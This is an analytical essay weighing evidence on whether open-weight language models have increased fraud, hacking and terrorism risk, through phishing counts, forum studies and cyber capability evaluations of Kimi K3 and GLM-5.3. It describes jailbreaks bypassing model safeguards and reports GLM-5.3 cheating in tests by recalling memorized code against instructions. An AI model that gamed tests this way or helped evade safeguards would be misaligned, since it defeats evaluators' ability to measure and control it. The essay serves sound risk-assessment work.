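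The true share is probably higher, though victims can blame AI for a message that a person wrote. Even a perfect count of AI fraud would not show whether open-weight releases had increased it.

#### Phishing

After the LLaMA leak, Jeffrey Ladish and others expected phishing more than any other harm. The Anti-Phishing Working Group's phishing count fell by about a quarter between 2023 and 2024, while open models were improving quickly. The count barely changed in 2025, the year DeepSeek released R1.

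This is some evidence against a large increase in phishing, but the series would be poor at detecting one. APWG counts a site once however many emails lead to it, so a scammer who used a language model to write better emails, or many more of them, could find more victims without adding a site. Other changes also affect the count. APWG attributed the fall in the second quarter of 2023 partly to Freenom, which stopped offering domain registrations in January 2023. Phishers had used the company's free domain names heavily for years.

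APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2023* counted 1,624,144 attacks, the highest quarterly total on record. The leak occurred that quarter, but 62% of the attacks came in January and February, before anyone had posted the files.

The size of the rise is also unclear. APWG originally reported 1,350,037 attacks for the last quarter of 2022, but gave 888,585 for the same quarter in its next report. The increase into early 2023 was therefore either 20% or 83%, depending on which figure is right, and that difference is larger than most effects a researcher might look for.

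Phishing increased again in 2026. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) counted 425,808 attacks in June, the highest monthly total since April 2023. In the same quarter, the security company Fortra saw an 88% rise in scams that try to get businesses to wire money. Much of that rise came from one gang, Scripted Sparrow, which sends fake invoices for executive coaching. A single gang can therefore change these figures as much as a new model might.

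Phishing counts don't always agree on the direction of change. The Cybercrime Information Center counted 1,206,064 attacks from November 2025 to January 2026 (*Phishing Activity*) and 1,028,332 in the next three months, a fall of 15%. APWG's count rose by 14% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. The periods differ by a month, but a researcher who wanted to show an effect of a model released that winter could report a rise or a fall by choosing between the two sources.

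#### AI incidents

Counts of AI incidents have risen too, but they are the least useful of the three series. Stanford University's AI Index, which uses the AI Incident Database, reported 123 incidents for 2023 in one edition and 233 for 2024 in the next. The second edition called the 2024 figure a 56% increase, which implies about 149 incidents for 2023. The 2023 count had apparently grown between editions, presumably because people kept submitting older cases.

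These yearly totals combine deliberate misuse with accidents, such as self-driving car crashes, and don't separate open models from closed ones. They also depend on what journalists choose to cover, and they rose during years when AI became far more common and received far more press attention.

### Before and after ChatGPT

Any rise in early 2023 is especially hard to attribute to LLaMA, because ChatGPT had come out three months before the leak and OpenAI released GPT-4 eleven days after it. The leak and GPT-4's release fell in the same month, so even monthly data can't separate their effects. If AI did increase crime in those months, ChatGPT is the much likelier cause, because it was free and ran in a browser, while LLaMA took technical skill to set up.

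The most direct attempt to measure such an effect comes from Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*. They used two public databases. On AbuseIPDB, website administrators report internet addresses that attack them or send spam. On Chainabuse, people report cryptocurrency scams. Luu and Samuel fitted the same equation to the weekly number of reports in each database:

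reports = starting level + (trend × weeks since the start) + jump after ChatGPT + (change in trend × weeks since ChatGPT) + error

Interrupted time series analysis extends the pre-release trend past the release date and measures how far the actual numbers differ from it.

| | AbuseIPDB | Chainabuse |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 464 million reported addresses | 281,115 scam reports |
| Period | January 2022 to October 2023 | January 2021 to October 2023 |
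| Trend before ChatGPT | 14,110 more each week | 4 more each week |
| Jump at release | 1,120,000 a week | 722 a week |
| Change in trend afterwards | 16,670 fewer each week (not statistically significant) | 10 more each week |

Both jumps were large, at about 24% of the predicted level for malicious addresses and 76% for cryptocurrency scams. Both were statistically significant, and the scam result held up when Luu and Samuel controlled for the price of Bitcoin.

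Luu and Samuel are wrong to call the later decline in malicious addresses trivial compared with the jump, because the decline accumulates. A drop of 16,670 every week, relative to the earlier trend, would cancel about 70% of the jump by the end of October 2023. If their estimates are right, the spike mostly faded within a year. That would be odd, since the technology kept improving and gaining users, though Luu and Samuel suggest that people became more aware of AI scams and that defences improved.

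The sudden start also makes the link to ChatGPT doubtful. ChatGPT can write a phishing email or a script, but it can't supply a million extra internet addresses a week. Attackers get those addresses by taking over other people's machines or renting servers, and it is hard to see how a chatbot could have suddenly increased the supply. The number of reports could also have risen just because more companies connected their security systems to AbuseIPDB, which accepts automatic reports.

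Cryptocurrency scams are a better candidate, since scammers need a lot of text. But the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, a few weeks before the release, leaving many customers anxious about their money and easy to deceive. Controlling for the price of Bitcoin would not remove that effect.

Luu and Samuel mention that a control series would help rule out other explanations, but their main analysis has none. They could, for example, have compared scams that rely on conversation with attacks that need no writing. Testing for jumps on dates when nothing happened would also have helped.

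The results are even weaker evidence about open weights. The LLaMA leak and the release of Llama 2 both fall within the period after ChatGPT, but the equation has no term for either. If the leak had caused a second jump, the equation would have counted it as part of the change in trend, which was downward for malicious addresses and upward for scams. AI plausibly contributed to the rise in cryptocurrency scams, but the study can't show whether open models had any part in it.

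### What offenders write on forums

Hughes and colleagues studied offenders rather than victims, using CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They searched it for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (having a model write a program from plain-language requests) and kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022 and 10 December 2025.

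That number greatly overstates how much offenders discussed AI. The search terms included ordinary words such as "model" and "prompt", and one matching post was enough to include a whole thread. Hughes and colleagues therefore narrowed the sample in two ways:

- A program grouped the threads by subject into 122 topics, 11 of which concerned AI. These AI topics never had more than 100 threads in a month. The true number was probably higher, because the program left 43.7% of threads unsorted when Hughes and colleagues checked it against forum sections devoted to AI.
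- Two researchers analysed 3,203 threads by reading them. They chose 600 by random sampling and the other 2,603 because a language model had flagged them as relevant. One of the two also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

The researchers flagged the threads using OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, which they ran on their own machines to keep the data private. About 80% of the threads it flagged were relevant, but it almost always put them in the wrong category.

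Hughes and colleagues found little disruption. Experienced offenders used chatbots to fix errors and write routine code, much as ordinary programmers do. Beginners got little out of them and were better off with the ready-made scripts already circulating on forums. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new software flaw or meaningfully improve malware. When one user explained how to use code from DeepSeek-R1 to hide malware from Windows, another replied that a security analyst would celebrate if this was the next generation of malware.

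AI made more difference in schemes that offenders had already automated, such as junk websites built to earn advertising money, social media bots and some romance scams. One user described people who gave "their local AI" a fake profile with photos and videos and let it answer messages by itself. A local AI almost certainly means a private copy of an open-weight model, so this is a rare account of one being used for deception. The user said these bots were easy to spot.

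Criminal chatbots attracted far more curiosity than use. Most threads about them were requests for free access or speculation about the future, and interest declined from early 2024. Fewer than 25 threads mentioned WormGPT at any one time. Users preferred mainstream products, especially ChatGPT.

#### Whether open models replaced closed ones

The forum posts also give some idea of whether open models undermine the safeguards on closed ones. From late 2024, users complained that jailbreaks for mainstream chatbots were hard to find and stopped working within a week or so. Some switched to open models, where a jailbreak keeps working. But they found these models slower and much less useful, and running them required expensive hardware.

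For most forum users up to 2025, then, an open model was a poor replacement for a closed one. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the safeguards on closed models add enough friction to limit large-scale abuse, though determined users can get around them. These safeguards would have achieved much less if free open models had been as good and convenient.

Open models improved a lot in the following months, so Hughes and colleagues took a further sample that ran to 10 July 2026. In it, forum members were adopting Claude, a closed model, in large numbers for routine programming. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and many people who finished a project with AI failed to make money from it.

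The study's main limitation is that it relies on forums anyone can join. Spies, ransomware gangs and other professional groups mostly communicate elsewhere, and people with a profitable method have a reason to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had brought real gains, someone would have started selling tools and guides based on them. This argument is good for products an offender can sell, but weaker for methods that stop working once everyone knows them. The finding of little disruption is therefore convincing for small-time cybercrime but provides little evidence about state hackers.

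#### The fraud communities on Dread

A second forum study, *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026), focuses on fraud. It covers 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments, dating from February 2018 to January 2026, from nine communities on Dread, a Reddit-like discussion site on the Tor network. At least one of 32 AI-related search terms appeared in 0.40% of the posts and 0.27% of the comments.

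Mentions of AI increased roughly twentyfold after ChatGPT's release, from only 1.4 a month to 29. The hacking community produced 62% of them, while the bank fraud community had three in eight years and the money laundering community had five. The paper's abstract states that AI "saturates" the communities where members share knowledge, but the topic appears in about 1% of the hacking community's posts and comments and much less elsewhere.

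As on the Cambridge forums, ordinary products came up most often. ChatGPT had 375 matches, while five criminal chatbots, including WormGPT and FraudGPT, had 109 combined.

The study is less informative about open models. Its search terms included Llama, Ollama and Vicuna but not DeepSeek, Qwen or Mistral, so a thread that mentioned only DeepSeek would not have counted. In both forum studies, mentions are also a poor measure of use, because someone who asks a chatbot to correct the grammar in a scam email has no reason to post about it, and some of the people who discuss WormGPT at length may never have tried it.

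### TeamT5's doubling

TeamT5 claims a much larger change. According to Bloomberg's August 2026 report, the company says Chinese state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, including DeepSeek and other open models, for routine tasks and to develop malware.

TeamT5 has good evidence that these groups used AI. NDTV's syndicated copy of the story, *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, describes scripts and logs that TeamT5 obtained from attackers. One group used DeepSeek to write attack code, and another used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. TeamT5 has published much less evidence for the claimed doubling.

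The article doesn't give the number of attacks before or after the increase, or the date the comparison starts. "Since they began" could mean early 2025 for one group and 2026 for another. Attacks would have more than doubled whether they rose from 10 to 21 or from 1,000 to 2,001.

It is unclear what TeamT5 counts as an attack. It could be a campaign, a victim, or an attempt to get into one computer. AI agents make it easy to probe hundreds of targets, so attempts could double while successful break-ins stayed the same. TeamT5 also sees only part of what these groups do, so its count would rise if it gained customers or obtained more of the attackers' logs.

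TeamT5's researchers said they could not always identify the model an attacker had used. In an attack on a Taiwanese company's email system, for example, they thought the Chinese model was "likely" DeepSeek. Some groups also used closed models. TeamT5 found that one group got Claude Code to move through a Taiwanese technology company's network, and the security company CyCraft found that a Chinese hacking-software firm had consulted ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank.

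The article also doesn't establish how the groups accessed DeepSeek. Researchers in the article mention the model's low running costs and the ability to customise it, which would be consistent with the groups running private copies. But Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, attributes its popularity to its power and "very low cyber guardrails", and DeepSeek's paid service offers both without users having to download the model.

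In January 2025 Taiwan reported that Chinese cyberattacks against it had doubled, according to *Cyber menu 2025*, a review by Estonia's Information System Authority. DeepSeek published R1 that same month, so R1 can't have caused the doubling. Earlier open models might have contributed, but tension between China and Taiwan is a simpler explanation.

Two other counts show much smaller increases in 2025, when R1 was available almost all year. According to The Washington Times (2026), Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted at least 2.63 million attempts a day to infiltrate critical infrastructure, up 6%. NSFOCUS's *2025 APT Annual Landscape Report* (2026) recorded 308 incidents worldwide involving advanced hacking groups, many of them state-backed, up 4%.

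These counts don't refute TeamT5. The bureau's figure probably consists mostly of automated probes, which would hide a rise in serious operations. Most of the change may also have come in 2026, after both counts ended. TrendAI (2026), part of the security company Trend Micro, reports that state groups used AI in more stages of their intrusions in the first half of 2026 than in any earlier half-year it had tracked. That finding doesn't show whether they made more attacks.

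AI could plausibly have helped Chinese groups attack more often, because it saves them time on manual work. TeamT5 could settle part of the question by publishing yearly attack totals for the same set of groups, including which model was used and how it was accessed, where known.

The claim has become stronger as others repeated it. OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, includes a summary labeled as AI-generated. It says that hackers more than doubled their attacks "by integrating" DeepSeek, whereas Bloomberg had written only that the rise came after the groups adopted AI. The summary also extends the claim from state-affiliated groups to independent hackers and omits the doubt about which model they used. Anyone who counts incidents from such a database will count this as a confirmed case of harm from DeepSeek.

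### Correcting for the detection gap

Case reports at least identify the model in many instances, and a researcher who knew how often misuse comes to light could correct the totals. The following numbers are invented. Suppose investigators detect half of all cases of closed-model misuse and one in twenty cases of open-model misuse, and in one year they publish 40 closed cases and 10 open ones. Dividing each count by its detection rate gives an estimate of the real total:

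- closed models: 40 ÷ 0.5 = 80 cases
- open models: 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200 cases

The published reports contain four times as many closed cases, yet open models account for two and a half times as much misuse.

The idea comes from a question Matt Salganik asked Narayanan and Kapoor after the LLaMA leak. He was comparing malicious with non-malicious use, but the same adjustment works for comparing open with closed models.

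AI as Normal Technology trusts software to detect machine-written text in bulk, and adds that anyone who tried to evade it might find it cheaper to write the text by hand. That argument is weak now, because a current model can vary its style on request at almost no cost. Hughes and colleagues found that offenders use AI to make their bots look less automated.

The correction has a serious weakness because nobody knows the detection rates. If investigators detected one in five cases of open-model misuse instead of one in twenty, the 10 reports would imply only 50 real cases, fewer than the 80 for closed models. At one in eight, the totals would be equal. The calculation shows that raw case counts understate open-model misuse, but not by how much.

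The low rate should also apply only to private copies, and detection rates change over time. If a closed provider went from detecting a quarter of cases to detecting half, its reports would double without any increase in misuse. A rising number of reports from OpenAI or Anthropic is therefore weak evidence that harm is rising.

### Verdicts by kind of harm

In the table, "shown" means harm rose and good evidence links the rise to open-weight models. "Plausible" means there are real cases or credible accounts of people misusing these models, but nobody has measured a resulting rise in harm. "Not shown" means the evidence meets neither standard.

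| Kind of harm | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mass phishing | Not shown | APWG counted fewer phishing sites in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023 |
| Romance scams and similar fraud | Plausible | Forum users describe private models that answer messages, but loss figures don't identify the model |
| Hacking by state-linked groups | Plausible | Some intrusions involved DeepSeek and had confirmed victims, but TeamT5's doubling has no published baseline |
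| Hacking by people with little skill | Not shown | Beginners on forums got little from AI, and the clearest success involved unnamed commercial services |
| Propaganda | Not shown | CopyCop very likely used Llama to write articles, but there is no sign that this increased its influence |
| Hate speech and harassment | Plausible | 4chan users made hateful chatbots with LLaMA, but nobody measured a rise in abuse |
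| Terrorist violence | Not shown | ChatGPT is the only tool named in the known plots |
| Sexual images of children and non-consenting adults | Shown, but for image models | The NTIA found documented increases after open image models appeared |

No harm from open-weight language models is rated "shown". This is mildly reassuring about mass phishing, since a very large increase in phishing would probably have affected the number of sites as well as the number of emails. It is hardly reassuring about romance scams, because the FBI's totals could include billions of dollars in losses from scams run on private models without showing it.

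## What the absence of a catastrophe shows

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a catastrophic misuse of an open-weight model. In an October interview, the Harvard computer scientist Stephen Casper discussed the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack as something that had not happened yet (Pazzanese, 2026, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*). Tech Against Terrorism's tracker includes more than 70 deaths, but they come from over 30 separate cases, so they don't contradict him. The hackers who used DeepSeek's models did real damage, but no published estimate for any of their intrusions comes near a billion dollars.

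This conclusion is firmer for violence than for hacking, because police search a mass killer's devices. A costly cyberattack is harder to trace to a model. Such attacks happened before language models existed (the NotPetya malware did roughly $10 billion of damage in 2017), and investigators often can't tell which tools the attackers used. A gang could use a private copy of an open model to cause a billion-dollar loss without anyone learning that a model was involved.

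### What 3.76 years without a catastrophe can rule out

The LLaMA weights leaked on 3 March 2023, which was 3.76 years before 5 December 2026. Suppose that catastrophes involving open models happen at random, at a constant average rate of r per year. The chance of seeing none in T years is then:

P(none) = e^(−rT)

To find the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well, set this chance to 5% and solve for r:

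e^(−3.76r) = 0.05, so r = 3.0 ÷ 3.76 ≈ 0.8 a year

The 95% upper bound is about four catastrophes every five years. If the true rate were higher, there would have been less than a 5% chance of getting this far without a catastrophe. The table gives the chance of no catastrophe for several possible rates, counting from the leak and from 27 July 2026, the date by which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had promised to publish the weights of its model Kimi K3.

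| True rate | Chance of none since the leak (3.76 years) | Chance of none since 27 July 2026 (0.36 years) |
|---|---|---|
| One a century (0.01 a year) | 0.96 | 0.996 |
| One a decade (0.1 a year) | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| One a year | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Eight a year | Practically zero | 0.06 |

The absence of a catastrophe is strong evidence against a rate of one a year. It is about 40 times as likely at a rate of one a century as at one a year, so anyone who predicted in 2023 that open models would soon cause yearly disasters was very probably wrong.

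The absence of a catastrophe is very weak evidence for choosing between a rate of one a century and a rate of one a decade. The chance of seeing no catastrophe so far is 96% at the lower rate and 69% at the higher, a likelihood ratio of only 1.4. Someone who began by giving the two rates equal odds should now put 58% on the lower one. A ratio of ten to one would require about 26 years without a catastrophe. But the difference between the rates matters a great deal for policy, since a government might accept open models if they led to one catastrophe a century and refuse to accept them if they led to ten.

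#### Why the early years count for less

The calculation assumes a constant rate, which is hard to believe when open models have changed so much. The LLaMA of 2023 could barely hold a conversation, while some open models of 2026 can break into a simulated company network. If we count only from 27 July 2026, the upper bound rises to about 8 catastrophes a year, which rules out only rates that nobody believes.

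Suppose that no open model before Kimi K3 could have contributed to a catastrophe, and that models at its level will cause one a year on average. There would still have been a 70% chance of no catastrophe between the leak and December 2026. The long period without a catastrophe was therefore likely even if the newest models are extremely dangerous. The bound is even weaker for attacks that take a long time to prepare, since nobody who used Kimi K3 to start a plot that takes a year could have finished by now.

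The early years, when models were weaker, still provide some evidence, but how much depends on why no catastrophe happened. If catastrophes are rare mainly because very few people want to kill large numbers of strangers, those years do count, because such people were as rare in 2023 as they are today.

### The bottleneck may lie outside the model

Sceptical terrorism scholars think that attackers mostly lack things a language model can't supply, such as materials, practical skill, trustworthy accomplices, and enough secrecy to avoid arrest. Attackers also tend to choose whatever is cheap, reliable and close at hand. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA built bombs around a Swiss pocket timer made to remind motorists about their parking meters, and many recent attackers have used knives and vehicles. Al-Qaeda did put significant resources into chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the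 1990s and early 2000s, but it never showed a serious operational capability.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, expects much the same of AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses.

A recent finding about closed models fits this explanation. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office said on 18 November that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked. The plans included mass-casualty bombings in American cities and strikes on the electrical grid. Almost anyone with a phone can use these chatbots, so if attackers mainly lacked a plan, there should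 have been many more attacks by now.

The explanation is much less convincing for hacking. A hacker needs no laboratory or chemicals, and an agent can do much of the work itself, as Vapor Panda's campaign against more than 200 organisations showed. Hackers may instead lack a motive to cause a catastrophe. A spy who wrecks a ministry's network loses his access to it, and a state that causes a billion dollars of damage risks retaliation. Extortionists are less constrained and are probably the most likely to cross the threshold, perhaps without meaning to do that much damage.

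### The models may not have been capable enough

Many people who worry about open weights accept that the models released so far were not very dangerous. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a 2026 forum post, argues that the danger will come from models that arrive soon, because anyone will be able to remove their safeguards as easily as people do today. On this view, the absence of catastrophes should end once an open model passes some level of capability. Governments and companies can partly check this claim in advance, unlike most claims in this debate, because they now test open models around the time of release.

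#### Kimi K3

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3's hacking skills in July, before the weights were due to be released. They describe the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

In the more realistic of the two tests, Kimi K3 attacked a simulated company network called The Last Ones. It started with a foothold inside the network and had to complete a chain of 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17. GLM-5.2, the best open model for hacking a month earlier, reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole chain in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven out of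 ten.

The other test, ExploitBench, used 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The most serious exploits make the browser run any code the attacker wants. The strongest models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. That is well short of a billion-dollar attack. The simulation was easier to attack than most real networks, since it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path to the end that was built in deliberately.

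The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests, so the scores overstate the help an ordinary customer would get from those models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the testers. The gap between open and closed models is therefore smaller for a malicious user than the scores suggest.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. On a set of multi-stage challenges, Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from setbacks, whereas GLM-5.2 had solved none of the challenges. On a harder set called FrontierCyber, Kimi K3 made progress but produced no verified solution.

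#### GLM-5.3

The next strong open model followed within weeks. On 14 August Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting flaws, and said it would therefore hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The warning deserves some weight because a delay puts the developer at a disadvantage, although developers also have a commercial reason to describe their models as powerful.

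Irregular later tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, and refused none of the offensive tasks. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. "At least once" is a generous standard, since a model that succeeds once in many tries may be of little use against a target that notices the failures, but a low success rate can be enough for an attacker with thousands of targets.

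*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular also caught GLM-5.3 cheating in separate tests. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after the testers had told it not to. This is a reason for caution about any score on known flaws, because a model may be recalling someone else's attack instead of writing its own.

By another measure, Anthropic's test of writing attacks, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, with a success rate of 12% compared with 14%. This is compatible with Irregular's results, because writing an attack on one flaw is a shorter task than taking over a network, and open models seem to fall further behind on long tasks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64%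 and 100% of the time and never succeeded against the safeguarded Claude models.

| Test | Best open result | Best closed result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, average step out of 32 | 17 (Kimi K3) | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, complete runs out of 10 | 1 (Kimi K3) | 7 |
| ExploitBench, full control out of 41 flaws | 0 (Kimi K3) | 20 |
| Irregular's attack scenarios | 3 of 13 (GLM-5.3) | 9 of 10, on a different set (GPT-6 Astra) |
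| Anthropic's test of writing attacks | 12% (GLM-5.3) | 14% (Mythos) |

#### How quickly open models catch up

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology put GLM-5.3 around four months behind, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer gap, using an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI.

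If the gap stays between four and seven months, open models will match the closed models of December 2026 between April and July 2027. However, UK AISI says it can't predict from its results whether open models will repeat the large jump that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

A model's cost matters as well as its skill. UK AISI estimated that one full-length attempt on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was clearly worse at the task, but someone could use it to attack 70 networks for the cost of one attempt with Opus.

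Some developers now try to limit the dangerous abilities of their open models. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot said in October it had removed hacking-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that it aims not to release weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Removing the material is more promising than training a model to refuse, since an attacker can't unlock knowledge the model never had. But an attacker could still teach the model to hack, and Moonshot kept the general programming skills that hacking depends on. Its aim for future releases would also still allow it to publish a model as dangerous as the best closed one.

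#### Biology

There is less public evidence about open models and biological weapons. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that leading models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. In 2025, OpenAI tried to adapt gpt-oss for biological misuse and the result fell short of the level OpenAI considers seriously dangerous, but that model is now more than a year old.

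CAISI examined GLM-5.2 in July 2026 and found that its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models' safeguards did. For a determined user with a private copy, though, the amount of information in the model matters, not its refusal rate.

UK AISI warns against extending its cyber results to other capabilities, so the gap of four to seven months may not hold for biology. Making a weapon also takes more than good answers in a test. Someone still has to obtain the materials, do the laboratory work and avoid getting caught, and written advice helps with only some of that. The sceptics' argument is therefore strongest in biology, although if they are wrong, far more people would die than in a cyberattack.

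Limited capability is a good explanation for the absence of catastrophic hacking until about the middle of 2026, but it is becoming a weaker one with each new model release.

### Luck and hidden preparation

The record does not rule out that the world was lucky. If the true rate were one catastrophe a decade, the chance of none since the leak would still have been 69%.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that many risks from advanced AI are "not only unobserved but unanticipated", so the central problem is that analysts can't list the possible catastrophes, let alone assign them probabilities. If this is right, reassuring tests for hacking and biology could miss the kind of attack that eventually happens. The argument doesn't show that the total risk is high, however, because any technology could have unknown dangers and the argument gives no way to estimate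 how large they are.

Hidden preparation is a more concrete worry. Antonia Juelich, an AI policy researcher at Cambridge, interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, one of the world's deadliest terrorist groups, in the summer of 2025 and early 2026. They told her the group had begun using AI years earlier, and Juelich argues that AI is now part of its fighting and daily operations. The group could therefore use AI for a long time before outsiders had a detailed account of it. Whichever models the group used, the case shows that a lack of published reports is poor evidence that terrorists aren't experimenting with AI.

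Preparation can explain the absence of a catastrophe only for a time, because plots eventually lead to attacks or arrests, or the plotters give up. If many groups had been using private models to prepare mass-casualty attacks since 2023, police should have found some of those models by now on seized computers. The public accounts of terrorist plots name only ChatGPT. This is moderate evidence against widespread preparation with the older models, but almost no evidence about models released since July.

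### Whether absence is evidence of safety

Özcan and colleagues take the firmest position in *Beyond the Binary*. They acknowledge that nobody has seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but write that "this absence should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". They add that, without tracking and evaluation before release, people may learn that a model was too dangerous only after someone has misused it.

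Taken literally, Özcan and colleagues' sentence is a little too strong. A catastrophe is more likely if open models are dangerous than if they are safe, so every year without one is some evidence of safety. The years so far have already made a rate of one catastrophe a year very hard to believe. But for the rates still in reasonable dispute, the likelihood ratio is only 1.4, so they are right in practice. The models released since they wrote in July 2025 have strengthened their point.

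The sceptics reply that a fear can last forever if the absence of disasters can't count as evidence against it. They point to earlier warnings. Politicians spent years predicting that terrorists would use weapons of mass destruction, and that fear helped justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In 2009 President Obama warned of terrorist cyberattacks, yet nobody has confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Security agencies also have less money and time to stop ordinary attacks when they spend them on imagined ones.

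This history is better evidence than the 3.76 years since the leak because it covers more time. Counting from 2001, 25 years without a catastrophic cyberattack by terrorists gives an upper bound of about 0.12 such attacks a year, nearly seven times tighter than the bound from the years since the leak. But this history has the same weakness as the early LLaMA years. Terrorists failed at cyberattacks when they had to recruit skilled hackers, and agents may remove that requirement. The sceptics also write about terrorists, and they consider hacking by hostile states and organised criminals potentially a far greater danger.

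*Guardrails Under Test*, an article about terrorists' use of AI, gives a different reason not to wait. It argues that a model's capability limits how much it can help an attacker, and that the extra help becomes observable only after the safeguards have failed. That is a good reason to distrust a quiet period for closed models. For open models, however, people usually publish copies with the refusals removed soon after a release, so if the open models of 2023 to 2025 could have given attackers a lot of extra help, some of it should have been visible already. The absence of a catastrophe is therefore slightly more reassuring about those older open models than the article's argument implies, though the detection gap reduces that reassurance.

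Capability tests are an alternative to waiting, but they have a similar asymmetry. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) raises the possibility that evaluations are better at identifying dangers than at ruling them out. If Kimi K3 completes an attack, the testers know that it can, but if it fails, an attacker with better tools, more attempts or further training might still succeed. UK AISI says its tests probably underestimate open models slightly because it did not try to get the best possible performance from them.

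Still, the tests are much more useful than the record of past misuse for deciding whether to release a new model, because they measure that model. The record mostly covers models that nobody would choose for a serious attack today. The sceptics have the better case about what terrorists did with the old models, but Özcan and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that this proves little about the next one.

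### The Belfer Center's predictions

On 15 October 2026 Casper, Juelich and colleagues published the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. In a pre-mortem, a group imagines that something has already gone wrong and works out how it happened. This one is about which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could lead to a major attack, and it ends with nine predictions that future events could prove false. It uses almost the same threshold as California's law.

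Casper told Pazzanese that AI companies and government institutes worry most about biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Casper also said that a very large incident will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards.

The prediction about models is worth having on record, but it is fairly safe because it covers every open model and many of the closed ones. It would be wrong mainly if attackers used a well-protected closed model or one far behind the frontier. After a disaster involving a closed model, almost everyone will say its safeguards were poor. The prediction would be a real test if someone decided before any attack which closed models count as well protected, for example by measuring how often simple tricks get past their refusals. It also leaves open whether an open or a closed model is the likelier source, the question that matters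 most for open release.

Others question the focus on biological, chemical and cyber attacks. A September commentary in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to take conventional threats such as bombs and guns about as seriously. An attack with conventional explosives could easily kill more than 50 people, and the known cases in which plotters consulted AI mostly involved conventional weapons.

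### What a catastrophe would prove

One catastrophe would change the estimates far more than the years without one have. If a catastrophic attack through an open model happened tomorrow, there would be one event in 3.76 years, which is about seven times as likely at a rate of one a decade as at one a century. The absence of any event so far is only 1.4 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one. Even after such an attack, the true rate would remain very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from less than one a century to about three every two years.

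A catastrophe carried out with the help of an open model would prove that such models can contribute to one. Whether it supported keeping weights closed would depend on how the attackers got access to the model and what else they could have used.

| How the attackers reached the model | What it would prove | What it would not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Private copy of an open model | No provider could have refused the requests or banned the user | That the attack would have failed with a closed model |
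| Open model on its developer's own service | The developer's monitoring failed | That publishing the weights made any difference |
| Closed model through an account | The provider's controls failed | That an open release would have been equally safe |
| Stolen weights of a closed model | The company failed to keep its weights closed | That closed weights don't help when a company does protect them |

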